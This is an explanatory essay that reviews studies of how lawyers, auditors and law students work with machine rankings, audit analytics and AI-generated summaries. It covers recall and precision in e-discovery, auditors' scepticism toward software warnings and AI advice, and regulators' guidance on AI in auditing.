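Lawyers never open most of the documents that a machine ranks low, whereas a radiologist can still see the parts of a mammogram that the software left unmarked. In a US civil case, each side can require the other to hand over the documents relevant to a request, except those protected by legal privilege. Lawyers use rankings to find these documents because there are often too many to read, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. They used to narrow the search with keywords, and they greatly overestimated how much they found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents on 51 subjects connected with a train accident. They stopped when they believed they had found at least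 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. The searches looked successful because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and the searchers could not see the relevant ones they had missed.

### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses a model that learns from lawyers' decisions. Grossman and Cormack recommend a form called continuous active learning. A lawyer starts with one or more relevant documents, which can be invented examples, and the model scores every other document by how likely it is to be relevant. The lawyer reads some of the top-scoring documents and labels each one relevant or not, and the model learns from these labels and ranks the remaining documents again. This repeats until very few of the top-ranked documents are relevant and those few add nothing new. The lawyers then set the unread documents aside.

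The model can be as simple as logistic regression, a common method that estimates how strongly each word or phrase indicates relevance and combines these estimates into a probability. For a request about destroying evidence, "shredding" would count heavily. In another form of TAR, the model selects the documents whose labels would improve it most, often those whose relevance it predicts with the least certainty. After a lawyer has labelled several thousand documents, the model classifies the rest. Lawyers could then hand over documents unread, but most prefer to read them first to avoid giving away privileged or irrelevant material.

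*Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020) reports that lawyers usually read only a sample of the documents that the model rates as irrelevant. They therefore find almost none of the relevant documents below the cut-off, so the loss on unflagged documents in the break-even calculation is about as large as it can be. Suppose lawyers would find 60% of the relevant documents if they read everything, and 80% of those above the cut-off if they read only the top of the ranking. The ranking then helps only if it places more than 75% of all relevant documents above the cut-off, because 80% of 75% is 60%.

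### Assisted and manual review on the same emails

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the best-known evidence that TAR can do this well. According to Keeling and colleagues, a federal court in New York relied heavily on this study and one other in 2012, when it became the first court to approve TAR.

The data came from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test search methods on shared collections. Eleven teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron for documents relevant to invented legal requests. Grossman and Cormack analysed two of the teams. One, from the University of Waterloo, used a learning model originally built to filter spam. The other, the company H5, used many very precise search rules. People on these two teams read an average of 1.9% of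 the collection for each request.

For comparison, law students or professional document reviewers had labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Grossman and Cormack used these labels to estimate how well the same reviewers would have done on the whole collection. The correct answers came from the same labels. The teams could challenge any label, and a senior lawyer responsible for the request ruled on each challenge. Labels that nobody challenged counted as correct.

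| Subject of the request | Assisted team | Assisted recall | Assisted precision | Manual reviewers | Manual recall | Manual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Waterloo | 77.8% | 91.2% | Students | 75.6% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Waterloo | 67.3% | 88.4% | Students | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 86.5% | 69.2% | Professionals | 25.2% | 12.5% |
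| Destruction of documents | H5 | 76.2% | 84.4% | Professionals | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 76.1% | 90.7% | Professionals | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 84.7% | | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The assisted teams had much higher precision on every request except the one about football. Their recall was far higher on two requests and not significantly different on the other three, and the difference in average recall could be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that assisted reviewers can match manual recall while reading only a fraction of the documents, and weaker evidence that they find more relevant documents.

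Some of the manual precision figures make the reviewing look worse than it was. The results for the first request imply that only about 2,500 documents, or 0.3% of the collection, were relevant. With so few relevant documents, wrongly flagging about 4% of the irrelevant ones would have given the students a precision of 5%.

Keeling and colleagues, litigators and consultants who use TAR in almost all their cases, object that the comparison was unfair. Grossman and Cormack had chosen the two teams most likely to show that TAR could beat manual review. Across all 24 sets of results from the eleven teams, average recall was 41.4%, well below the manual reviewers' 59.3%, although the two averages cover slightly different requests. Grossman and Cormack's study shows what skilled teams achieved with good methods, so a law firm that buys a TAR product cannot assume it will get the same results.

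The appeals are another weakness. The teams could consult the senior lawyer for up to ten hours beforehand and then argue their appeals to the same person, while the manual reviewers had no chance to reply. The teams won about 90% of their appeals. The organisers had also sampled only a small share of the documents that no team had flagged, so overturning a label on one of those could count up to 150 times as much as overturning a label on another document. Grossman and Cormack point out that the process also helped the manual reviewers, since any mistake the teams didn't challenge counted as correct. That is true, but it doesn't make the rulings impartial. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry, and Grossman was the senior lawyer who ruled on the request about destroying documents.

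Keeling and colleagues also complain that people on the winning teams corrected the machine's mistakes, so the study cannot show how well the machine would do alone. This matters mainly to lawyers who plan to hand over documents without reading them first.

### Mistakes or differences of opinion?

Reviewers disagree a great deal about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack calculate that when two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation, they agreed on only 28% of the documents that at least one team had marked relevant. If relevance were only a matter of opinion, it would make little sense to say that one review had caught more than another.

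To find out why professional reviewers had rejected 211 relevant Enron documents that an assisted team found, Grossman and Cormack reread them. They judged 65% relevant on any reasonable reading, including an email containing the words "I'll be shredding" and another asking a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues. Another 31% were relevant under the senior lawyer's written guidelines, though a reviewer might have read the request differently, and only 4% were truly debatable.

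In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) extended this check to all seven TREC requests and to documents that reviewers had wrongly accepted. They thought the senior lawyer had been clearly right to overturn the reviewer on nearly 90% of the documents and clearly wrong on about 5%. The remaining 5% or so were debatable, though the two had expected most of the documents to be borderline.

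They also asked eleven e-discovery experts to pick out, without a ruler, which of 25 printed T shapes were taller than they were wide. The experts disagreed widely, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 96%, even though every T had a right answer, since its height and width differed by more than 5%.

It is less certain which documents are relevant than where the T shapes were, because Grossman and Cormack judged relevance themselves. When Grossman rechecked ten of her own rulings, chosen because Cormack doubted them, she confirmed only five without reservation. In their 2020 chapter, they instead attribute disagreement between competent teams to the subjectivity of relevance. Both explanations are probably partly right. Professional reviewers do miss obvious documents, such as the email about shredding, but a recall figure also depends on whose judgement counts as correct.

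### What the lawyer adds to the machine's results

A lawyer who reads the machine's top-ranked documents can remove irrelevant ones, but may also throw out relevant ones. In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017), Cormack and Grossman estimated this effect by simulating reviews on 49 subjects in a collection of 567,528 documents. They used labels that expert assessors had made more than twenty years earlier, taking two assessors' labels in turn as the reviewer's decisions and a third assessor's labels as the correct answers.

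| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| Everything the machine selects | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| One person screens the machine's selection | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| A second person also settles disagreements with the machine | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

The machine selected 94% of the relevant documents for the reviewer, who then rejected about two in five of those relevant documents. Few clients would want the unscreened selection, though, since 94% of it was irrelevant. In an airline antitrust case that Grossman and Cormack mention in their 2020 chapter, one defendant handed over 3.5 million documents with a recall of 97%, but only about 600,000 were relevant, and the other side had to find them among the rest.

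Reviewers can reject a correct find because they are tired, overlook part of the document, misunderstand it or press the wrong key. They may also have a narrower idea of relevance than the lawyer in charge. At TREC, a professional reviewer marked as irrelevant an automatic warning that told an employee to delete unwanted items from a full mailbox, but the senior lawyer counted such messages as relevant to the destruction of documents. In the simulation, some of the rejected documents that counted as correct finds may also have been ones that two competent people would judge differently.

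The ranking could also affect the reviewer's standards. Cormack and Grossman cite research suggesting that people who see a higher proportion of relevant documents become less likely to call a given document relevant. Near the top of a ranking, a borderline document may look weak compared with the strong ones before it. Further down, almost everything is irrelevant, and lawyers might miss the rare exceptions for the same reasons that radiologists miss rare cancers. The simulation could not measure either effect, because its labels were fixed in advance.

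The last row of the table suggests a better use of the machine, which is to choose the documents a second person should check. The second person read only documents that the machine had ranked high and the first reviewer had rejected, or that the machine had ranked low and the first reviewer had accepted. This added about 750 readings per review and raised recall by nine points, with no loss of precision. It is efficient because reviewers make many of their mistakes on documents where their decisions conflict with the machine's ranking.

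The benefit was smaller when the reviewer was already very good. Roger Christman, a state archivist in Virginia, had read 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. Cormack and Grossman simulated how he would have done with TAR and a second check, and used his later blind judgements to estimate the correct answers. TAR would not have helped him find more of the relevant emails, since average recall was 93% with it and 95% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But precision rose from 83% to 88%, and the average amount of reading fell by more than half.

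### Does human searching improve the ranking?

People can also help decide which documents the reviewer sees. In the 2016 TREC evaluation, two teams chose documents from former Florida governor Jeb Bush's emails by searching and reading, while a baseline program chose them automatically. A server supplied the relevance labels, so the evaluation tested how well each method selected documents, not how well people judged relevance.

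The main score was R-precision, the share of the first R documents selected that are relevant, where R is the total number of relevant documents for the subject. Precision and recall are equal at that cutoff. For example, one subject had 38 relevant documents, and 33 of the first 38 that one team submitted were relevant, for a score of 0.87.

*Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) compared an automatic program with two human-assisted teams on 34 subjects. The program averaged 0.71, and the teams averaged 0.67 and 0.51. The program's lead over the better team could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.012 to 0.095. Its lead over the other team is unlikely to be due to chance.

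Grossman and colleagues then looked for other explanations. The better team had read more than a hundred documents per subject, on average, before submitting any, although the rules required teams to submit documents as they read them. On the subject with 38 relevant documents, the team had actually read 83 documents, and the automatic program had found 37 of the 38 after the same number. When the program was given a similar allowance on every subject, it scored 0.79, while the two teams scored 0.67 and 0.61.

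The weaker team might have lost points because many of the documents it selected had never been labelled by a person and so counted as irrelevant. Grossman and colleagues read a sample without knowing which documents had labels, and found that 10% of the unlabelled ones were relevant, compared with 79% of the labelled ones. The better team disputed some of the official answers. When both were scored against the team's corrected answers, with the same allowance for prior reading, the team scored 0.73 and the program 0.74.

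The researchers conclude that the automatic program remained "the method to beat". Two of them had developed its method, but even the rival team's answers gave the people no advantage. Expert searching helped little in selecting documents, at least on subjects like these. People might still contribute more by judging documents after the machine has found them.

### The dispute over attorney review

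Keeling and colleagues use their own experiment to show the value of that judgement. In a real case with more than 10 million documents, they set a model to find 75% of the relevant ones. About 80.7% of the documents it selected were relevant. Lawyers then screened the selection using a protocol written by experts in the case. In a sample of 1,602 documents, the lawyers kept 1,384 and rejected 218. The experts agreed with 161 of the rejections but judged the other 57 documents relevant. Keeling and colleagues report that screening raised precision to 96.4% and lowered recall by only 2.67 points.

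Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, reply that these numbers are wrong. If 80.7% of the sample was relevant, it contained about 1,293 relevant documents and 309 irrelevant ones. The lawyers removed 161 of the irrelevant documents, leaving 148 among the 1,384 they kept, which gives a precision of 89.3%. They also removed 57 of the relevant documents, which lowers recall from 75% to 71.7%.

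Grossman and Cormack's arithmetic is sounder. The reported 96.4% is 100% minus the share of the sample that the lawyers wrongly rejected (57 of 1,602), not precision. Grossman and Cormack's corrected figures are still estimates, because Keeling and colleagues give no expert verdicts on the 1,384 documents that the lawyers kept, and the proportion of relevant documents in the sample may have differed somewhat from 80.7%.

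Even with the correction, the lawyers removed about half of the irrelevant documents and lost only 4% of the relevant ones, compared with about 40% for the reviewers in the simulation. This is probably partly because the lawyers followed a protocol written by the experts who later judged their decisions. The lawyers also started with mostly relevant documents, while 94% of the documents in the simulated reviewers' selection were irrelevant.

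The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that lawyers who screen a machine's selection gain precision and lose recall, and both recommend using TAR. The evidence shows that a good TAR process can match ordinary manual review with much less work, but not that either machines or lawyers are better in general. Grossman and Cormack point out that a single case without confidence intervals cannot establish that lawyers are superior. Results from two teams picked for their strength also cannot establish that TAR is usually superior.

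Neither side's recall figures measure whether a review found the documents that could decide a case. Keeling and colleagues cite a survey in which companies handed over an average of almost 5 million pages in major cases that went to trial, but the parties marked only 4,772 as exhibits. A review could find 80% of the relevant documents and still miss most of the important ones, particularly if they look unlike the examples used to train the model. Grossman and Cormack accept this in their 2020 chapter and recommend extra keyword searches of the discarded documents for unusual but important material.

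### Checking the discarded pile

Lawyers usually read a random sample of the documents they have discarded to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of those documents that is relevant. When relevant documents are rare, this rate will be low however bad the review was, yet lawyers often treat a low rate as proof that the review worked.

Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 documents contains 10,000 relevant ones, or 1%. Reviewers select 5,000 documents, of which 4,000 are relevant, and discard the other 995,000, which include 6,000 relevant ones. The elusion rate is therefore 0.6%, and a lawyer could truthfully tell the court that 99.4% of the discarded documents are irrelevant, even though the reviewers found only 40% of the relevant documents. If they had discarded the whole collection, the elusion rate would still be only 1%.

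Even when the sample contains no relevant documents, the review may have missed many. If a lawyer reads 1,600 of the discarded documents and none is relevant, the true elusion rate could be as high as 0.23%, at 95% confidence. In a discard pile of 995,000, that would be almost 2,300 missed documents. If the review had found 4,000 relevant documents, its recall could be as low as 64%.

If an elusion test samples only documents that the machine ranked low, it also misses relevant documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. In Cormack and Grossman's simulation, the machine's cut-off excluded 6% of the relevant documents, while reviewers rejected another 39% that the machine had found, which such a test would have missed.

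To estimate recall for the whole process, meaning the share of all relevant documents that it finds, Grossman and Cormack propose sampling 400 documents that the lawyers selected, 400 that they read and rejected, and 1,600 that the machine excluded. An independent reviewer labels all 2,400 in mixed order without knowing where each came from, since a reviewer who knows that a document was discarded may expect it to be irrelevant. If the machine finds 85% of the relevant documents and the lawyers recognise 85% of those, overall recall is about 72%. If the lawyers also narrow the collection beforehand with keywords that capture 85% of the relevant documents, overall recall falls to about 61%.

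Large language models can now do a first-pass review by reading the request and labelling each document directly. The systems in these comparisons were much simpler, and as late as 2020 Grossman and Cormack knew of no deep-learning method that had proved effective for TAR. A language model might discard far fewer relevant documents. But if the lawyers checking its selections rejected the same share of relevant documents as the reviewers in the simulation did, final recall would be only about 59%, even if the model had found every relevant document.

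## Do auditors act on the warnings their software raises?

In the simulated legal reviews, lawyers rejected two in five of the relevant documents that the software had found. Auditors can also dismiss correct warnings from their software. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. Much of the evidence comes from the company itself, so auditing standards require professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing that evidence critically.

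Auditors now run software tests, called audit data analytics, on company data. Some check every transaction in a ledger, where auditors used to check a sample, and list those that break a rule, such as a payment with no matching purchase order. Others compare an account with other data, such as budgets, industry trends or staff numbers, to find figures that don't fit. The auditor must then investigate each exception, by questioning managers or collecting more documents, or decide that it is harmless.

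Testing every transaction produces many more exceptions than testing a sample. If 1% of 100,000 payments look odd, a sample of 60 will usually contain one of them or none, but a full test will list 1,000. Li points out in *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey* that auditors do not have the budget to investigate all of them. In the mammography experiments, radiologists' performance fell most on cancers the software had not marked, but an audit test can flag a problem correctly and still achieve nothing because nobody follows it up.

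### A red flag on somebody else's chart

Whether auditors follow up a warning may depend on who built the test that raised it. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2023; final version in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, September 2025), Li, Brazel and colleagues asked 173 auditors in the Netherlands, with 4.5 years' experience on average, to check one division's sales in an invented case about a manufacturing company. Reported sales had grown in line with earlier years, the budget, the industry and related accounts. But the company had far fewer customers and employees than the year before, a mismatch that earlier research had found at companies that committed fraud. Everyone worked under the same pressure, with the budget for the task almost spent and a filing deadline close.

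Most of the auditors received the data as five charts, one of which showed the drop. The researchers varied where the charts came from. One group wrote down how they would build such charts, read that they had already spent many hours on the work, and drew one chart themselves, which showed nothing unusual. Another group learned that a colleague, Sam, had made the charts. A third group learned the same thing and also received a memo on the hours Sam had spent collecting and checking the data. All three groups then saw the same five charts.

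| Where the charts came from | Wanted more testing | Would pursue the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor helped build them | 54% | 37% |
| A colleague built them | 26% | 21% |
| A colleague built them and wrote a memo | 34% | 47% |

The first measure counts anyone who wanted more testing. The second counts auditors who wrote that they would test the mismatch, ask the company's managers about it or report it to their own manager. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* combines the two measures, describing the 54% as people who wanted more work and took the matter to their boss or the company.

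The difference between the measures matters because the best-known result, 54% against 26%, comes from the less specific one, wanting more testing. With about 35 auditors in each group, that gap is ten people, and chance would seldom produce one that large. On the second measure, pursuing the mismatch, the gap was six people, which is weak evidence. The memo's eight-point effect on wanting more testing could easily be due to chance, although Joe Brazel, one of the researchers, calls 34% "substantially better" in the NC State release. The rise from 21% to 47% in pursuing the mismatch is much stronger evidence that memos help.

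A fourth group worked from the underlying figures without charts, and 53% of them said they would pursue the mismatch, 32 points more than among the auditors who inherited charts. The charts displayed the only red flag in the case, so *s* in the break-even condition was 100%, but *g* was negative. An aid that displays every red flag can apparently still leave reviewers worse off. However, the two groups had only about 34 people each, and they did not differ significantly in how many wanted more testing.

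Auditors without the charts spent 42% longer on the data than those who had helped build them, and opened the raw figures an average of 4.4 times, compared with 2.5. The two groups were about equally likely to act. The charts therefore saved time without making auditors less sceptical, provided the auditors felt the charts were theirs.

Auditors who inherited the charts seem to have noticed the mismatch. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything in the data looked inconsistent, a similar share of each group mentioned it. This suggests that the groups differed mainly in what they did about the warning, although a direct question may remind people of something they had passed over.

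Li and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. People develop this feeling by controlling something, knowing it closely or putting effort into it, and it makes them feel responsible for it. An auditor who feels that a test is theirs should therefore feel more obliged to deal with its results. Auditors who had helped build the charts rated their ownership at 4.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, against 3.6 for those who inherited them. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

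The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third factor. Building the charts appeared to increase ownership, which in turn appeared to increase the demand for more testing. The estimated indirect effect was 0.16, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.38. The interval excludes zero, but 90% is a fairly lenient standard. In the 2023 draft, the researchers found no such path for the memo, although in the abstract of the published paper they attribute both effects to ownership. When they split the auditors by how empathetic they were, the memo helped only the more empathetic half, raising the share who would pursue the mismatch from 11% to 55%. Each group in that split had very few people.

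Ownership is still a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is modest. The researchers assigned the charts at random, but they could not assign the feeling of ownership, which they measured after the auditors had made their decisions. Deciding to investigate a problem may have made auditors feel more involved in the test that revealed it. The researchers also checked one rival explanation, that auditors trust a test more when they know how it was made, but confidence in the charts was similar in all the groups.

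Few auditors will be able to build all their own tests. Those in the study said they already inherited 38% of the analytics they used, and large firms increasingly have a central team that runs the first tests and passes on the exceptions. Sam was a member of the same audit team, so auditors may feel even less ownership of a test from a distant office or an AI system, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

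### When most warnings are false

Auditors also have good reasons to ignore many warnings. Suppose a ledger contains 100,000 payments, of which 20 are misstated. Software that flags 90% of the misstated payments and 1% of the sound ones will produce 18 correct alerts and about 1,000 false alarms, a precision of 1.8%. At 20 minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 340 hours, or 19 hours for every misstatement found. An auditor who dismisses any one alert unread will be right about 98% of the time, but if auditors dismiss every alert, all 18 misstatements get through.

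Auditors, like radiologists, have to tell real warnings from false ones. A radiologist can dismiss a false mark in seconds, but an auditor may need hours to rule out a false warning, and the extra questions can delay the audit, push it over budget and annoy the client. *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) tested how a tool's false-alarm rate affects practising auditors' responses to its red flags. Auditors showed less professional scepticism in response to the flags when the rate was higher. Consistent rewards for scepticism increased it only when the rate was lower.

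A calculation with invented numbers shows why the same reward might work in one case and fail in the other. Suppose that investigating a red flag takes ten hours, and that missing a real misstatement does damage worth 2,000 hours of work, mostly to investors. If one flag in 50 is real, dismissing a flag saves ten hours but causes an expected 40 hours' worth of damage, so investigating is worthwhile overall. But if only a twentieth of the damage falls on the auditor, through a lawsuit or a lost promotion, the auditor's expected loss from dismissing the flag is two hours. Even with a reward worth five hours for investigating, the auditor is three hours better off ignoring it. If three flags in 50 are real, the auditor's expected loss rises to six hours, and the same reward is enough to make investigating worthwhile.

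Rewards can even backfire. Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer studied what happens when a supervisor rewards an auditor for a justified investigation that took extra time and found nothing. According to NC State's *Encouraging skepticism in auditors* (2021), auditors saw the reward as a lucky escape and became more cautious about risking another such investigation. They were then less sensitive to red flags and less willing to report severe ones to their managers. When the supervisor gave such rewards consistently, auditors became more sceptical. Occasional rewards will therefore probably do little for a firm, and Barr-Pulliam and colleagues' results suggest that regular ones won't do much either while its software raises too many false alarms.

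Better software could help a great deal. If the tool in the first example flagged 0.1% of the sound payments instead of 1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, precision would rise to 15%, and auditors could clear the whole list in about 39 hours. But if a firm cuts false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, the software will also miss more misstatements. Li's review warns that auditors may not expect such misses, because a test that covers a huge amount of data can seem to have caught everything. Older evidence suggests that they may not search for themselves. Seethamraju and Hecimovic's *AI Use in Auditing* summarises a 2011 study in which novices who relied on a decision aid identified fewer weaknesses in a company's controls than novices who had to explore on their own. If a firm raises its threshold too far, its auditors may therefore ignore fewer warnings but make more omission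 errors.

### Sound advice that auditors discount

Auditors also sometimes reject good advice because it comes from AI. This matters most for estimates that depend on judgement, such as the value of an asset that nobody has recently traded. Li's review describes an experiment by Commerford and colleagues in which auditors received evidence that contradicted management's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

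Some of this distrust may be self-protection. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors, published in full in *Contemporary Accounting Research*. The auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their strongest skill, and others about the importance of their weakest.

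Next, the auditors assessed a discount rate that a client's managers had used to value an asset. A discount rate converts future income into today's money, and a rate that is too low overstates the asset's value. A valuation specialist advised that the managers' rate was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same for every auditor, but some learned that the specialist had relied heavily on AI and others that the specialist had relied on it less.

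Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI, and rated the specialist as less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skill did not discount the advice. The first experiment had only these two groups, so the researchers might have created the discount by making people dwell on their weaknesses. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their journey to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did. Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, reports that the team recruited through several major firms in the Netherlands and ran the experiments on paper to prevent distractions.

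The specialist was always right in these experiments, so relying more on the advice was always better. The experiments therefore cannot show whether auditors who feel secure in their skills also become better at telling good AI advice from bad. The same writing exercise might make an auditor more willing to accept a wrong valuation. The advice also came from a human expert who used AI, and auditors may respond differently to software that advises them directly.

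Peecher and colleagues point out that an auditor who rejects AI advice can end up being less sceptical of the client. The advice in the experiments challenged the client, and auditors who discounted it accepted more aggressive estimates from management. Ignoring a red flag has the same result, since the client's figure stands unless the auditor acts. Some auditors might still see rejecting the advice as a form of scepticism, because they worry about relying on AI. The paper cites a survey by Caseware, an audit software company, in which 88% of auditors thought that AI tools risked undermining professional judgement.

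### What the regulators have said

The main audit regulators in the US and UK have both warned about how auditors use AI. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI* (2025) reports that George Botic, then the board's acting chair, cautioned against over-reliance at an accounting conference in December 2025 and said that AI could "erode qualities that go to the core" of being an effective auditor. He also thought that better risk assessment and tests of whole populations could greatly reduce the risk of missing irregularities. The PCAOB has had new leadership since February 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of letters from auditors, investors and others have urged it to put AI near the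 top of its agenda.

In March 2026, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The risks it covers include faulty output, poor fit with auditing standards and misuse of output that may be sound. Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026) says this misuse includes auditors misunderstanding what the AI has produced. The FRC presents the guidance as good practice and says it was not responding to failures it had found.

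The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review as ways to gain appropriate confidence in AI output, and leaves firms to judge how much of each they need. Firms and the individuals in charge of an audit remain fully accountable. In the example of the ten-hour investigation, accountability helps if it makes auditors bear more of the damage from a dismissed warning. But auditors will only bear that damage if someone later discovers the dismissal, and a week before the guidance appeared, the FRC announced fewer formal inspections and more reliance on firms' own quality systems, according to Board Agenda. Those systems would need to record which warnings auditors dismissed and check some of the dismissals.

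At EY, one of the four largest audit firms, the share of inspected audits in which US inspectors found serious deficiencies fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026), a post on the legal site TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including AI. However, EY also changed its training and moved work around, and King & Spalding's *PCAOB Acting Chair Botic Delivers Remarks at the AICPA Conference* (2025) reports that early results showed fewer such deficiencies across the large firms. A serious deficiency means that inspectors thought the auditors had too little evidence for their opinion, so the rate can fall without auditors catching more misstatements.

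Most of the experimental evidence concerns charts, rule-based tests and specialists' advice, but auditors now also use AI to summarise minutes, categorise contracts and match documents to samples. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, by Holmstrom and Peters, proposes two experiments on generative AI. It is a registered report proposal, which sets out hypotheses and methods before any data is collected, so it contains no results.

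In both experiments, some auditors would complete a task on a bank's expected loan losses themselves, and others would prompt a generative AI to do it. The first experiment would measure junior auditors' motivation afterwards. The second would give more senior auditors another audit task and measure the quality of their judgement on it. Some of them would first rank the things that make work rewarding. Holmstrom and Peters expect auditors who hand over the first task to feel less in control and less competent, and so to do worse on the next one. If they are right, an AI that makes no mistakes on its own task could still lead auditors to miss problems elsewhere in the audit.

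## What do reviewers miss when they work from an AI summary or draft?

An auditor who reads an AI summary of a year's board minutes may never learn that the directors discussed a lawsuit in March. If the summary omits the lawsuit, every sentence in it may still be true, and nothing looks wrong. The auditor would have to open the minutes to find the lawsuit, but has no particular reason to open them rather than another document.

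An invented example shows how often reviewers might need to go back to the source. Suppose they catch 70% of problems when they read full documents. AI summaries include 80% of the problems, and reviewers catch 85% of those because the summaries are short and clear. Reviewers who read only the summaries catch 68% of all problems. To get back to 70%, they must also read about one in seven of the full documents, chosen at random because they cannot tell which summaries are incomplete. If the summaries include only 70% of the problems, reviewers must also read half of the full documents and lose much of the time they saved.

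Drafts create a different problem. A doctor who answers a patient from scratch has to read the message, work out what might be wrong and then write. A doctor given a finished reply can skip most of this unless something in the reply seems objectionable. A fluent reply based on the wrong diagnosis may contain no odd sentences, so the doctor will notice the mistake only by working out their own answer, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

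### Law students with summaries and highlighting

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared two forms of AI help on the same legal documents. In early 2022, they recruited 206 students from nine US law schools to read three complaints, which set out a plaintiff's claims and start a lawsuit. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some saw AI highlighting, some saw both, and the rest worked without AI. All the students answered multiple-choice questions about details, such as the state in which a debt collector had its address for service. They also rated the strength of the plaintiff's case and explained their rating.

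Both forms of help came from one model, which Thomson Reuters already used to help its legal editors write summaries. The highlighting was a by-product of the model's summarizing, with darker blue shading behind words that had more influence on the summary.

Students with highlighting alone took 30% less time on average than students without AI, finishing in 941 seconds (about 16 minutes) rather than 1,338 (about 22 minutes). Students with only the summary took about as long as those without AI. Adding the summary to the highlighting seemed to slow students down, although the evidence is weaker.

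Neither form of help changed accuracy much. Accuracy ranged from 85.4% for students with both forms to 87.7% for students with only the summary, a difference that chance could easily explain. A modest loss could still have gone unnoticed in groups of about 50. The researchers tested for equivalence only by checking whether the gap was smaller than half a standard deviation, about 7 percentage points here.

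The summaries probably made so little difference because they were far too short to replace the complaints. One began "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race" and added only that the discrimination concerned his terms of employment. Nobody could have answered the detailed questions from that sentence, and the full complaint stayed on the screen throughout. The experiment therefore tested summaries that students read alongside the source. Omissions are much more dangerous when people read only the summary.

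The same sentence presents the plaintiff's allegation as fact, yet two expert lawyers had judged it ready to publish. Law students know that a complaint gives one side's account, so they could still recognise the claim as an allegation, and those with summaries rated the plaintiffs' cases no more favourably than those without. Someone without legal training might have mistaken the sentence for a court's finding.

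The experiment does not show what happens when the AI is wrong. Thomson Reuters supplied 100 random complaints with their summaries, and the researchers chose only from the 58 whose summaries both lawyers considered ready to publish. The students saw none of the nine summaries that satisfied neither lawyer. For the break-even condition, this means Nielsen and colleagues measured the gain in speed when the aid was right but could not measure the loss when it was wrong.

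The students could also tell when they had found the passage that answered a question, and Nielsen and colleagues suspect that they kept reading until they did. With a strict time limit, the researchers would expect highlighting to improve accuracy instead of speed. A reviewer looking for an undisclosed debt can't tell whether they have missed one, because overlooking a debt feels the same as reading a document that contains none.

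Highlighting did not appear to narrow the students' reading the way AI marks narrowed radiologists' search of mammograms. In a companion analysis, Nielsen and colleagues found that students divided their time between the parts of a complaint in the same proportions with and without highlighting. Students with highlighting also did no better on the questions whose answers the model had shaded. These results suggest that the highlighting did not distract students, but they leave the 30% saving largely unexplained. Badly placed shading might have a different effect.

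An earlier study by Norkute and colleagues, described by Nielsen and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether people can check a summary. Two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries for correctness and style. With the same shading, their time per document fell from 148 to 83 seconds. Highlighting words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary saved no time. The reviewers said the shading made them trust the summaries more. Shading could help a reviewer catch omissions, since the model may have missed an important passage that has no blue shading. But the reviewers had to bring every summary up to an acceptable standard, and their work was not scored for quality, so it is unclear whether their faster checks caught as many errors.

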